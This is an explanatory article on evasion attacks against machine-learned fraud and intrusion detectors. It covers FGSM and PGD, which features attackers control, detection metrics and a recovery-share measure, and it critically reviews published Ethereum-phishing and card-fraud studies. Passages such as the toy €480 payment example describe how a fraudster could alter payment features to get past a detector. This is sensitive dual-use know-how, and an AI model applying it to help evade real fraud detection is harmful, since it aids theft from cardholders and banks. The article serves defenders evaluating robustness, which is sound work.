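# Defending intrusion and fraud detectors against evasion: methods and how much detection they restore

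## How detectors of malicious activity work and how they are evaded

Banks, payment processors and network operators use machine-learned classifiers, called *detectors*, to separate malicious activity from ordinary activity. In payments, a detector labels each transaction as fraudulent or legitimate. In network security, it labels each flow (the packets that two machines exchange over one connection) as an intrusion or normal traffic. People alone could not do this work, because a payment system may handle millions of transactions a day and have tens of milliseconds for each, according to the chapter *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection* in the Fraud Detection Handbook, an open textbook from the Université Libre de Bruxelles.

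Fraudsters and intruders adapt by altering the data a detector receives, which can sharply reduce how much malicious activity it catches. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) reviews experiments by Apruzzese and colleagues in which three intrusion detectors caught 93% to 97% of malicious flows under normal conditions. After the researchers added random amounts to three features of each flow, the same detectors caught 31% to 34%. Anyone defending such a detector needs to know how much of the lost detection a defence restores, and how much the defence worsens the detector's performance when nobody is attacking.

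### From a payment to a score

A raw payment record holds a time, an amount, a customer number and a terminal number. Most of these are useless to a classifier in raw form, since the size of a terminal number, for example, has no meaning. The bank therefore computes *features*, numbers whose size means something. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* derives flags for night and weekend, the count and average size of the customer's payments over the last one, seven and thirty days, and the share of the terminal's recent payments that proved fraudulent. That last feature is calculated with a one-week delay, because frauds take time to discover. For a network flow, typical features are the bytes exchanged, the duration and the number of packets.

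In an invented example, someone uses a stolen card to spend €480 at an online electronics shop at 02:40 on a Tuesday. It is the card's fifth payment in 24 hours, and 1.5% of the shop's recent payments were frauds. A toy detector uses four features: the amount, the number of payments on the card in 24 hours, the shop's recent fraud rate, and a night flag, which is 0 or 1. The bank puts the first three on a common scale by subtracting each one's average over past payments and dividing by its standard deviation.

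| Feature | Raw value | Scaled value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €480 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Night | yes | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Payments in 24 hours | 5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Shop's fraud share | 1.5% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The toy detector is a logistic regression. It adds the contributions, subtracts a constant (3.5 here) and turns the result z into a fraud score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The weights and the constant come from training on past payments whose labels the bank knows. For this payment z is 4.3 − 3.5 = 0.8, which gives a score of 0.69. This is above the *threshold* of 0.5 that the bank has set, so the detector flags the payment as fraud.

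Real detectors are bigger. Many banks use boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and others use neural networks. These detectors still take in a list of numbers, compute a score, and use a threshold to turn the score into a label.

### Evasion and what the attacker knows

An *evasion attack* alters a malicious input after training so that the detector labels it legitimate, whereas *poisoning* corrupts the training data. An input altered so that the detector misclassifies it is an *adversarial example*. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues regard evasion as the more pressing problem for payments, because outsiders rarely have access to a bank's training data and would need to inject a huge number of transactions to shift it.

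How much damage an attacker can do depends partly on what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including the weights in the table above. Few real fraudsters know this much, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains that white-box attacks are still useful for testing a detector against the worst case. NIST's definition also covers the *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it.

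In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the detector's output, which may be a score or just a yes or no. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Even that many can be hard to make in payment fraud, where every query is a purchase on a stolen card. Lunghi and colleagues point out that an approved payment can also mislead the attacker, because it may still lead investigators to block the card later. Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. For example, the attacker might know which features the bank computes but nothing about the model's weights.

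A *transfer* attack gets around a limit on queries. The attacker trains a substitute detector, runs a white-box attack on it and sends the resulting inputs to the real target. This works when both models make the same mistakes, which they often do. Alatwi and Morisset describe such an attack by Usama and colleagues on two traffic classifiers. It cut a neural network's accuracy from 96.3% to 2% and that of a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, from 96.4% to about 64%.

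### The two standard test attacks

Most of the defence results in this field rest on two white-box attacks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or *FGSM*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the list of features, y the true label and θ the detector's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the detector's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to move each feature to raise the loss, and the sign function keeps only the direction. Every feature then moves by the same amount ε, the *perturbation budget*, which is the largest change the test allows.

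In the toy detector all four weights are positive, so lowering any feature of a fraudulent payment raises the loss. With ε = 0.5, FGSM lowers each feature by 0.5. The sum z drops by 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.7) = 1.25, from 0.8 to −0.45. The score falls from 0.69 to 0.39, and the payment gets through. Goodfellow and colleagues trace the weakness to the way these small changes add up. For a fixed ε, the total shift grows with the number of features, and real detectors can have hundreds.

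For logistic regression FGSM is exact, meaning that no other change within the budget does more harm. A neural network is different, because its gradient changes from point to point and one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or *PGD*, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it essentially as

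xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π pulls the result back inside the budget around the original input. With α = 0.2, the scaled amount of the invented payment goes from 3.0 to 2.8 to 2.6 to 2.4, and Π returns it to 2.5. FGSM is the one-step case.

Mądry and colleagues trained models with a min-max objective, in which PGD searches for the worst allowed change to each input and the model is then fitted to that change. To check that PGD finds something close to the worst change, they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. That is good evidence for image classifiers and a reasonable guess for fraud detectors, but it doesn't prove that no stronger attack exists. A defender who wants proof needs a *certificate*, which guarantees that no change within a stated bound alters the detector's answer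 for a given input.

Boosted trees have no usable gradient, so projected gradient descent (PGD) cannot run on them. A tester who tried it would see no damage, but that would not show that the model is robust. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial detectors, therefore evaluates tree models mainly with black-box attacks.

### Feature space and problem space

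FGSM edited the list of numbers directly, but a fraudster can only send a bank a payment. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this distinction. The *problem space* Z contains the real objects, such as payments, packets or programs, and the *feature space* X contains the lists of numbers that describe them. A feature mapping φ takes an object z to its features, φ(z) = x. An attacker who has worked out a promising x′ usually cannot invert φ to find a matching object, because several objects may share one list of features and some lists belong to no object.

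The altered payment is a list of the second kind. Its amount of €410 is possible, but its night flag of 0.5 matches no time of day. Its payment count has dropped from five to four, though the fraudster cannot undo earlier payments. The shop's fraud share has fallen from 1.5% to 1.0%, and the fraudster does not control that figure and probably cannot see it. Of the four features, only the amount and the hour are plainly *controllable*. If the fraudster lowers the amount to €410 and changes nothing else, z is 0.4, the score is 0.60 and the detector still flags the payment, even though the full set of changes evaded it in feature space.

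The budget can also mislead by excluding changes that are easy to make. Making the same €410 purchase at noon takes the fraudster almost no effort, but it moves the night flag by 1.0, twice what ε allows. The score drops to 0.45 and the payment passes. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues describe their budget as a stress test, not a model of the effort an attack requires.

Real objects bring further complications. Changing one thing about a payment can move several features at once. The Handbook's averages include the current payment, so a smaller purchase also lowers the card's average spending over one, seven and thirty days. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned movements *side-effect features*. They also set four conditions for a problem-space attack:

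- The attacker must have the means to make the change.
- The altered object must still do its job (a fraud must still yield money, an intrusion must still intrude).
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive any filtering that happens before the detector.

An altered input that could exist as a valid flow or financial record is a *feasible example*. Counting only feasible examples can greatly change a test's results. Zeng and colleagues ran an unconstrained PGD-type attack on a neural detector of simulated card fraud and left it nearly useless. But none of the altered records that changed the detector's classification were valid, largely because the attack had turned binary fields into fractions. When they repaired those fields after every step, an average of 17 valid records per run changed the classification.

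### Measuring detection

Fraud is rare, making up 0.17% of payments in the public card dataset that Zeng and colleagues use. The table uses an example of 100,000 payments, of which 200 (0.2%) are frauds, including the €480 purchase. It compares a detector that flags nothing with a hypothetical working detector, before and during an attack in which the fraudsters alter all 200 frauds.

| | Frauds caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
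|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.80% | 0% | undefined | 0% |
| Working detector | 160 | 240 | 99.72% | 80% | 40% | 0.24% |
| Same detector, attacked | 40 | 240 | 99.60% | 20% | 14% | 0.24% |

*Accuracy* is the share of all payments that the detector labels correctly. The detector that flags nothing has the highest accuracy, and an attack that lets 120 more frauds through lowers accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A defence paper that reports only accuracy on data like these therefore gives almost no evidence of whether the defence works.

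The other columns, explained in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics*, are more informative. *Recall* is the share of frauds that the detector catches. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are real frauds. The *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate payments that it flags. Investigators can check about one payment in a thousand, so the Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* treats any false-positive rate above 0.1% as too high. The working detector in the table has a rate of 0.24%, so its false alarms alone would exceed what investigators can check.

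Unlike recall, precision and the false-positive rate, *PR-AUC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. To compute it, a tester gradually lowers the threshold, notes the precision each time recall rises, and averages those precisions, weighting each by the rise in recall. Suppose the invented payment, scored 0.69, ranks first among ten payments. The only other fraud ranks fourth, behind two legitimate payments scored 0.45 and 0.40. Precision is 1 at the first fraud and 2/4 at the second, so PR-AUC is 0.75. After FGSM lowers the invented payment's score to 0.39, it ranks third. The precisions become 1/3 and 2/4, and PR-AUC falls to 0.42.

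Random scoring gives a PR-AUC equal to the fraud rate, which is 0.2 in this list and 0.002 in the table above, so a PR-AUC of 0.4 can be respectable where fraud is very rare. The more familiar ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and nearly all of it covers false-positive rates too high for any bank to tolerate. The areas under the two curves can rank detectors differently. In one of the Handbook's comparisons, a deep decision tree has a higher area under the ROC curve than a shallow one (0.788 versus 0.763) but a lower PR-AUC (0.309 versus 0.496).

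*Attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs that get past the detector. A report of this rate needs to state which inputs were counted. In the table, 160 of the 200 altered frauds get through, or 80%. But the detector was already missing 40 of the 200 before they were altered. A tester who counts only the 160 frauds it originally caught, 120 of which escape once altered, will report 75% for the same attack.

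### Recovery share

A defence's *recovery share* is the part of the lost performance that it wins back:

recovery share = (defended score under attack − undefended score under attack) / (undefended clean score − undefended score under attack)

The score can be recall, PR-AUC or any other measure that rises as detection improves, and "clean" means without an attack. A value of 0% means the defence did not improve the score under attack, and 100% means the defended detector scores as well under attack as the undefended one did before it.

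In experiments by Apruzzese and colleagues, a random forest detector, which pools the votes of many decision trees, had a recall of 0.97 on clean flows and 0.34 under attack, a loss of 0.63. Adversarial training, which adds altered malicious flows with their correct labels to the training data, raised recall under attack to 0.60, a recovery share of 0.26/0.63, or 41%. Deleting the three attacked features before training, a simple form of *feature hardening*, raised it from 0.34 to 0.89, a recovery share of 87%.

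The 87% figure, which makes deletion look like the clear winner, leaves out the recall lost when there is no attack. The attack changed only the features that were deleted, so the hardened detector's recall should be about 0.89 with or without an attack. The original detector's recall was 0.97 without an attack, eight points higher. That loss may well be worth accepting, depending on how often attacks occur. Lunghi and colleagues warn that a bank that overestimates the threat will continuously raise more false alarms and miss more ordinary fraud.

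False alarms need the same scrutiny, because a defence can raise its recovery share by flagging more activity. A detector that flags every flow is worthless, yet it has a recall of 1 under any attack, which in this experiment would give a recovery share of 105%. More realistic defences can also increase false alarms. If one raised the working detector's false-positive rate from 0.24% to 0.5%, the bank would face about 260 more false alarms per 100,000 payments, which is more than the total number of frauds. A recovery share means little without the defended detector's clean recall and false-positive rate, or its clean PR-AUC.

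The ratio also becomes unstable when the attack does little harm. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tests, on online payments with a realistically limited attacker, the attack lowered PR-AUC only from 0.433 to 0.412, and adversarial training raised it to 0.453, which gives a ratio of 195%. The 0.021 loss from the attack was smaller than the 0.033 by which the undefended scores typically varied between training runs.

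## Setting out what an attacker can change and measuring the undefended detector

A defence's recovery share depends on how the tester attacked the undefended detector. The invented €480 payment got past the toy detector when FGSM changed all four features, but not when only the amount changed. Before measuring any loss of detection, a defender needs to work out which features an attacker can change and by how much.

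### Sorting traffic features by who controls them

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) sorts the features of a network flow into three groups. The attacker in this scheme controls the machine that opens the connection, but not the machine that answers or the network in between.

- *Directly controllable* features depend only on what the attacker's machine sends. Examples are the number of packets and bytes it sends and its TCP flags, the markers that open, manage and close a connection.
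- *Indirectly controllable* features summarize traffic that the attacker only partly determines, such as the rate of connections to a service. The attacker can shift them by behaving differently for a while, but cannot set them precisely.
- *Uncontrollable* features depend on the answering machine, the network or the monitoring equipment. Examples are the number of bytes that come back and the round-trip delay.

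Li applied the division to five public datasets of labelled traffic that researchers use to train and test intrusion detectors.

| Dataset | Features | Directly controllable | Indirectly controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 41 | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 41 | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 25 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 82 | 25 | 32 | 25 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 83 | 27 | 32 | 24 |

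The attacker directly sets 56% of the features in CIC-IDS-2018 and 30% in HIKARI-2021. Part of that gap arises because Li used all 82 features of HIKARI-2021 but kept 25 of the original 79 columns in CIC-IDS-2018, dropping timestamps, columns that barely vary and near-duplicates.

Li's companion paper, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), names the features in each group. The 14 features in CIC-IDS-2018 include the destination port, the protocol, counts of packets and bytes sent, and five TCP flags. The 25 in HIKARI-2021 also include statistics on the size of the data sent and the delays between the attacker's own packets.

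Sorting timing features into these groups takes judgement. Attackers schedule their own packets, so Li counts the delays between them as directly controllable in HIKARI-2021. CIC-IDS-2018 records delays between packets travelling in either direction, which depend partly on how fast the server replies, so Li counts them as indirectly controllable. Two columns with nearly the same name can therefore belong in different groups, and a defender has to find out how the monitoring software computes each one.

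A feature is "controllable" if the attacker can set its value, even if changing it would make the attack fail. The destination port is controllable because an attacker can write any port number into a packet, but an attack on a web server has to reach the port where that server listens.

To turn the division into a test, Li scales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and permits only these changes:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε if feature i is directly controllable, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ otherwise

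With ε = 0.05, an attacker can change each directly controllable feature by up to 5% of its range in the training data. For a byte count that ranges from 0 to 100,000, that is 5,000 bytes. Li considers budgets below 0.15 plausible for most flow statistics and treats 0.30 to 0.50 as an upper bound.

Li generated altered flows against one boosted-tree detector and transferred them to another, LightGBM. Averaged over budgets from 0.01 to 0.50, the attack succeeded on 48% of flows in CIC-IDS-2018 and 44% in HIKARI-2021. It succeeded on only 8% in RT-IoT2022, which has the most directly controllable features of the five datasets. The number of controllable features is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and how heavily the detector relies on them matters more. On an online payments dataset, valid evasions fell from about 94 to 4 per run when Zeng and colleagues froze the fields that a fraudster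 cannot change.

### Sorting payment features

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides the features of card payments into those the fraudster controls (such as the amount), those the fraudster knows but does not control (such as the card number) and those the fraudster does not know (such as the card's payment history). Considering knowledge as well as control is sensible for payments, because a fraudster who cannot see what a cardholder usually spends cannot tell whether €410 will look high or low. Earlier attacks on bank detectors avoided this problem by assuming that malware on the victim's device records past payments, which takes much more work than stealing a card number.

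Li's three groups also fit payments. Applied to the toy detector's features and two others, they give the following.

| Feature | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Direct | The fraudster chooses it |
| Time of day | Direct | The fraudster chooses when to pay |
| Payments on the card in 24 hours | Indirect | The fraudster can wait or pay again, but cannot undo earlier payments |
| Card's average spending | Indirect | Each payment moves it, from a starting point the fraudster rarely knows |
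| Shop's recent fraud share | None | It depends on other people's payments and on what investigators find |
| Card brand | None | It comes with the stolen card |

A fraudster can also switch to another shop, which changes all the shop's features at once. This is a gamble, because Lunghi and colleagues noted in 2023 that neither customers nor fraudsters normally know a shop's fraud share. They also describe an attack on a bank's detector by Carminati and colleagues, who found that the attacker could freely change only two features, the time and the amount.

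An attacker can change more in a loan application. According to Zeng and colleagues, a borrower can influence the stated income and the loan's amount, purpose and term, but cannot edit the credit bureau's records or the lender's internal risk scores.

Payments also differ from flows in where an attack starts. FGSM and PGD move an existing malicious input a short distance. *FRAUD-RLA* points out that a card fraudster has no existing payment to preserve and can pick any amount at any hour, so a single budget ε around an "original" fraud is hard to justify. Pierazzi and colleagues allow separate lower and upper limits for each feature, which suits payments better. For the invented card, the amount could range from a few cents to the card's limit and the hour could take any value, but the 24-hour payment count could fall only as earlier payments drop out of the window.

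### What a real alteration must satisfy

Who controls a feature determines only whether the attacker can change it. The altered flow or payment must also have a valid format, be internally consistent, still achieve the attacker's goal, and be worth the effort and money it takes.

Format is the easiest condition to check. Packet counts are whole numbers, flags are 0 or 1, payments are not negative, and a card has only one brand. Li measured the effect of ignoring format on NSL-KDD, where 17 of the 20 directly controllable features take whole-number values. Rounding these features after the attack made no measurable difference at a budget of ε = 0.01, but it lowered the attack success rate by 3.6% at 0.05 and by 22% to 26% at 0.15 and above. A good part of the successes at those larger budgets therefore relied on fractional values.

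Consistency is harder, because many features depend on one another. Zeng and colleagues use a loan dataset in which the monthly instalment must satisfy

instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

where L is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A $10,000 loan at 1% a month for 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the loan to $9,000 and leaves the instalment alone, the record contradicts itself, since the correct figure is now $298.93. A simple check would reject it before the detector saw it.

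Freezing every feature outside the attacker's direct control can create the same kind of contradiction. In UNSW-NB15, Li lets the attacker change the number of bytes sent but freezes the sending rate, which depends on that number. Unless the duration changes in proportion, no real flow could have those values. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses the same three groups but recomputes derived features after each change. It warns that some altered records may still not correspond to packets anyone could send.

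That warning also applies to whether an altered attack still works. A flooding attack that sends far fewer packets may no longer overwhelm its target. Since nobody can prove in general that two programs behave alike, Pierazzi and colleagues count function as preserved when the original and altered objects both pass a set of tests. For network traffic, this means sending the altered packets and checking that the intrusion still works, which Li did not do. Li's reported constraint violation rate of 0% confirms only that the software did not change the frozen features.

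To keep its function, an altered payment must still get the money or goods to the fraudster. Looking plausible to a person, one of the four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set, matters less for payments than in most fields. Investigators see only the few payments that the detector ranks as most suspicious, so they will probably never see a bizarre payment that the detector passes.

The remaining condition is what each change costs the attacker. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) proposes modelling attackers as limited by money rather than by the size of the change, and as gaining more from some frauds than from others. In the invented example, cutting the payment from €480 to €410 costs the fraudster €70 of goods, while moving it to noon costs nothing. The fraudster may also lose the use of the card after a failed attempt. Estimating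 these costs requires knowledge of the business that a public dataset does not contain, and most tests leave the costs out.

### The Ethereum study

Once the features are sorted, the defender can attack the undefended detector and record how much detection is lost. *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (2024) is a useful example, partly because such a measurement can go wrong in many ways. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared ledger on which anyone can send its currency, ether. Each transaction records the sender's and receiver's addresses, the amount, the time and the fee, which Ethereum counts in units called gas. Phishers trick users into sending them ether, and classifiers are meant to detect those transactions.

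The study used two datasets. The smaller has 23,472 transactions, of which 7,483 are phishing. The larger has 71,250, of which 57,000 are benign, 11,143 are scams, 3,106 are phishing and one is a fake coin offering. The researchers trained three classifiers on each dataset: a random forest, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a transaction using the labels of the most similar transactions in the training data.

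The attacks on the smaller dataset altered one field at a time. They moved timestamps forward by between five minutes and a day, swapped addresses for others in the dataset, or changed amounts by either one fixed percentage or a random percentage for each transaction. The next table gives accuracy, then phishing recall.

| Alteration | Random forest | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
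| None | 98.8% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 94.5% / 100% |
| One hour later | 97.3% / 94% | 96.3% / 94% | 90.0% / 84% |
| One day later | 95.0% / 86% | 94.5% / 88% | 83.4% / 62% |
| All senders swapped | 87% / 60% | 92% / 79% | 85% / 67% |
| All receivers swapped | 84% / 51% | 93% / 83% | 93% / 93% |
| Fixed change in amount | 69% / 2% | 69% / 2% | 96% / 98% |

The counts of predicted labels show that the study's table for amounts has its benign and phishing columns reversed, and the last row here corrects for that. Random percentage changes in the amount did almost no harm to any of the three. The paper does not state the size of either change, so it is hard to say why one did severe damage and the other almost none.

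On the larger dataset, the researchers used simple rules to change the addresses and the amount in phishing transactions. For scams, they changed the gas limit and gas price. They also applied FGSM to the amount, the gas fields and the time.

| Share labelled correctly | Random forest | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, unaltered | 96.34% | 96.98% | 41.49% |
| Phishing, rule-based edits | 1.31% | 1.18% | 2.15% |
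| Phishing, FGSM | 47.69% | 0.75% | 0% |
| Scams, unaltered | 99.50% | 98.68% | 67.06% |
| Scams, rule-based edits | 14.27% | 14.16% | 7.60% |

The study concludes that transactions need more reliable classification. The fall from 96.34% to 1.31% is the paper's strongest evidence for this because it is measured only on phishing transactions and results from edits to a few named fields, whereas much of the other evidence is harder to interpret.

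### Reading the Ethereum results critically

When the researchers replaced the addresses in the larger dataset with new ones, none of the three classifiers caught any phishing or scams. All three still scored 80.22% accuracy because they labelled every transaction benign. Benign transactions make up 80% of the dataset (57,000 of 71,250), and a random test sample could easily contain 80.22%. The 69% accuracy after the fixed change in amounts has the same explanation, since 68% of the smaller dataset is benign.

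Accuracy also understates milder losses in detection. The one-day time shift lowered the random forest's accuracy by under four points but its phishing recall by 14 points. It lowered the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy by 11 points and its recall by 38.

A similar coincidence appears in intrusion detection. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested a random forest with a clean accuracy of 99.98%. Changing every feature by 0.01 standard deviations reduced that to about 27%, whereas a neural network's accuracy was still 95.5%. Benign flows make up 26.7% of their data, so the forest may have been labelling nearly everything benign, although accuracy alone cannot confirm this. Their features also include a numerical code for each flow's identity and the time it occurred. A forest that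 had learned to recognize particular flows by these codes would fail if the codes changed even slightly.

Another problem with the Ethereum study is that it altered benign transactions as well as malicious ones. The largest address test on the smaller dataset changed all 23,472 rows. In one FGSM test on the larger dataset, the decision tree's accuracy fell from 99.64% to 9.54%, mainly because it flagged nearly all benign transactions, which is a failure through false alarms rather than evasion. An attacker trying to get a phishing payment past a detector has no reason to alter other people's payments, and usually can't.

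Including benign inputs in the attack success rate can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In Li's tests of large language models as intrusion detectors, the average attack success rate on HIKARI-2021 was 31% over all flows but 57% over malicious flows alone.

The clean scores on the smaller dataset are also suspect. The study's predicted labels add up to 23,472, the size of the whole dataset, but a held-out fifth would contain about 4,700 transactions. The researchers therefore appear to have tested the classifiers partly on their training data. That would help explain the perfect phishing recall before the attack. It would also exaggerate the loss from the attack, because some of the lost recall would have come from memorizing the training data rather than from an ability to detect new phishing.

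Nobody can repeat the FGSM test or judge how close it came to a worst case, because FGSM needs a gradient, none of the three classifiers has one, and the study names no substitute model that could have supplied it. The untargeted tests were certainly not worst cases. Random changes to all the fields left the random forest at 95.81% accuracy, while changes to the addresses alone lowered it to 80.22%. An attacker who can edit every field can choose to edit only the addresses, so a worst-case test of changes to all the fields would have lowered accuracy at least as much.

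The study recommends addresses and times as the main inputs because they resist manipulation, but its own results conflict with this advice. The smaller dataset offers some support, since changing these fields did less damage than the fixed change in amount. On the larger dataset, however, changing them disabled all three classifiers. Changing the addresses wiped out detection of phishing and scams, and changing the time and block number reduced the random forest's accuracy from 99.02% to 80.25%, again about the benign share.

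According to its abstract, the paper examines how well adversarial training and better feature selection work, and its conclusion describes both as effective, but it reports no results for a defended model. It therefore gives the detection lost under attack but not how much of that loss the defences restore. The abstract of its longer successor, *Evaluating the Vulnerability of ML-Based Ethereum Phishing Detectors to Single-Feature Adversarial Perturbations* (Alghuried, Alkinoon and colleagues, 2025), also describes both measures as effective but gives no figure.

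Another doubt is that the successor's features include the category of each address, such as "phishing" or "scamming". This field largely reveals the label the detector is meant to predict, so the detector's clean score is little evidence of how it would treat an address that nobody has reported yet.

### Who controls the altered Ethereum fields

The study did not sort its fields by who controls them. Doing so requires knowing who sends each transaction. A victim sends the payment to the phisher, who becomes the sender when later moving the money on.

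| Altered field | Phisher's control when the victim sends | Phisher's control when the phisher sends |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving address | Direct | Direct |
| Sending address | None | Direct, among accounts the phisher owns |
| Amount | Indirect | Direct |
| Gas limit and gas price | Indirect | Direct |
| Attached data | Indirect | Direct |
| Block time and number | Indirect | Indirect |
| Gas used by the transaction | Indirect | Indirect |
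| Gas used in the block so far | None | None |

The receiving address is the only field the phisher fully controls in both cases, and a new one costs almost nothing. A detector that recognizes phishing by known addresses works like a blocklist, so a new address defeats it. The address tests on the larger dataset, where the researchers introduced unseen addresses, are therefore the most realistic of the field-by-field tests, and they also produced some of the detectors' worst results.

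The tests on the smaller dataset swapped in addresses that already belonged to other users. A phisher cannot send from an account without its private key and earns nothing from a payment redirected to a stranger's account, so these changes fail the requirement that an altered attack still work.

The time shifts produce inconsistent transactions because the researchers changed the timestamp but not the block number. Blocks arrive in order every few seconds, so a transaction made a day later would be several thousand blocks further along. The shifts still show that the detector learned when the phishing in its training data happened, since moving the date by one day cut its recall by 14 points. Every future transaction will have a later date, so recall would probably fall even without an attacker.

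Alghuried and Mohaisen (2026) reviewed Ethereum phishing detectors in *Phishing in Wonderland* and found that attackers can manipulate many of the proposed features. They also found that researchers often skip robustness tests, and that many adjust the mix of phishing and benign transactions in ways that make their results look better.

### A card-fraud detector under FGSM

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, avoided several of the Ethereum study's errors. They used the public dataset of 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They held back a fifth of the data for testing. Their detector was a logistic regression, so they could run FGSM on it directly, without a substitute model. They altered only frauds that the detector already caught, and they reported recall.

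Recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56 at ε = 2.2, while accuracy stayed at 0.99. The published figures fit a test set of 101 frauds, of which the detector caught 93 before the attack and 57 after it. Precision fell from 0.17 to 0.11, as it would if the detector missed 36 more frauds and raised the same number of false alarms. The 0.36 loss in recall is a usable starting point for judging a defence. A defence that raised recall under attack to 0.74 would have a recovery share of 50%. But even before the attack, the detector raised about 450 false alarms on some 57,000 legitimate payments. This 0.8% rate is about eight times what the Fraud Detection Handbook considers too high, so a bank would need a stricter threshold, and the loss in recall at that threshold could be quite different.

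Budgets larger than 2.2 did no further damage. In a logistic regression, every step in FGSM's direction lowers the fraud score, so a large enough budget should bring recall to zero. This rules out the explanation Fok and colleagues suggest, that very large changes may push frauds too far from their original distribution to have any more effect. A numerical fault is more likely. When the detector is almost certain of a fraud, the computer may round its score to exactly 1, which makes the gradient 0, and FGSM then leaves the payment unchanged. If that happened here, the 0.56 understates the damage that the same budget could do.

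The researchers then gave the 36 successful examples to a random forest trained on the same data, and 34 got past it. This 94% "transferability" covers only frauds that had already got past the first detector, so it is not the forest's overall failure rate. Before the attack, the forest caught 95% of frauds. If the 36 examples replaced their originals and the other frauds stayed unaltered, its recall would be between about 61% and 66%. That is still a serious loss for a detector the attack never targeted, although few fraudsters could obtain the labelled payments needed to build the first detector.

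How much a real fraudster could achieve is much less certain. To protect customers, the dataset's publishers replaced 28 of its 30 features with principal components, which are weighted mixtures of undisclosed originals. FGSM moved each component by 2.2. In the one altered fraud that the paper prints in full, the last component goes from −0.15 to −2.35. Nobody outside the bank can therefore say what change to a payment would produce that shift, or whether any would. For the same reason, Zeng and colleagues could not write meaningful validity rules for this dataset.

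The size of the budget also matters. When Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network on the same data with ε = 0.1, PR-AUC fell from 0.683 to 0.598, well within the variation between training runs, and no alteration changed the network's label for a payment. Their test sets contained only about ten frauds each, so this is weak evidence of safety, but it suggests that much of the loss in *Foe for Fraud* comes from allowing very large changes.

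A fraudster plainly controls only two features in the card dataset, the time and the amount. In the printed example, the attack moved the payment by 2.2 seconds and reduced the amount from 19.73 to 17.53. Running the attack on those two features alone would show a bank how much detection it could lose, but Fok and colleagues did not do this.

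## Choosing features and tree models that limit the attacker

A defender who knows which features an attacker can change can build the detector without them, so that changing them no longer affects the score. But the detector also loses the information those features carried. In the toy payment detector, the fraudster controls two features, the amount and the hour, which contributed 3.0 of the 4.3 points behind the €480 payment's score. Without them, the bank would have to judge the payment on the card's recent activity and the shop's record. It would then miss more fraud or, if it lowered the threshold to compensate, flag more honest customers.

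Researchers disagree about how much a detector loses by using fewer features. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) describes the published conclusions as contradictory, and two later results on network traffic still seem to conflict.

### Two results on feature removal

*Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, by McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues, reports a weaker result for feature removal than Alatwi and Morisset's review suggests. In the review's account of the paper, a detector reached 86.86% accuracy on FGSM examples after its most vulnerable features were removed, with no drop in accuracy on unaltered traffic.

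McCarthy and colleagues took 50,000 flows from CICIDS2017, a public dataset of labelled traffic. About half were ordinary traffic and half came from DDoS attacks, in which many machines flood a server. Their classifier labelled every unaltered flow correctly, but FGSM cut its accuracy to an average of 58.57%, with a standard deviation of 15.03 points. They then removed the feature that FGSM had changed most, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process. Average accuracy under attack rose to 78.63%, with a standard deviation of 8.23 points. The 86.86% reported in the review is this mean plus one standard deviation. Calculated from the mean, the defence restored 48% of the lost accuracy, whereas the review's figure would give 68%.

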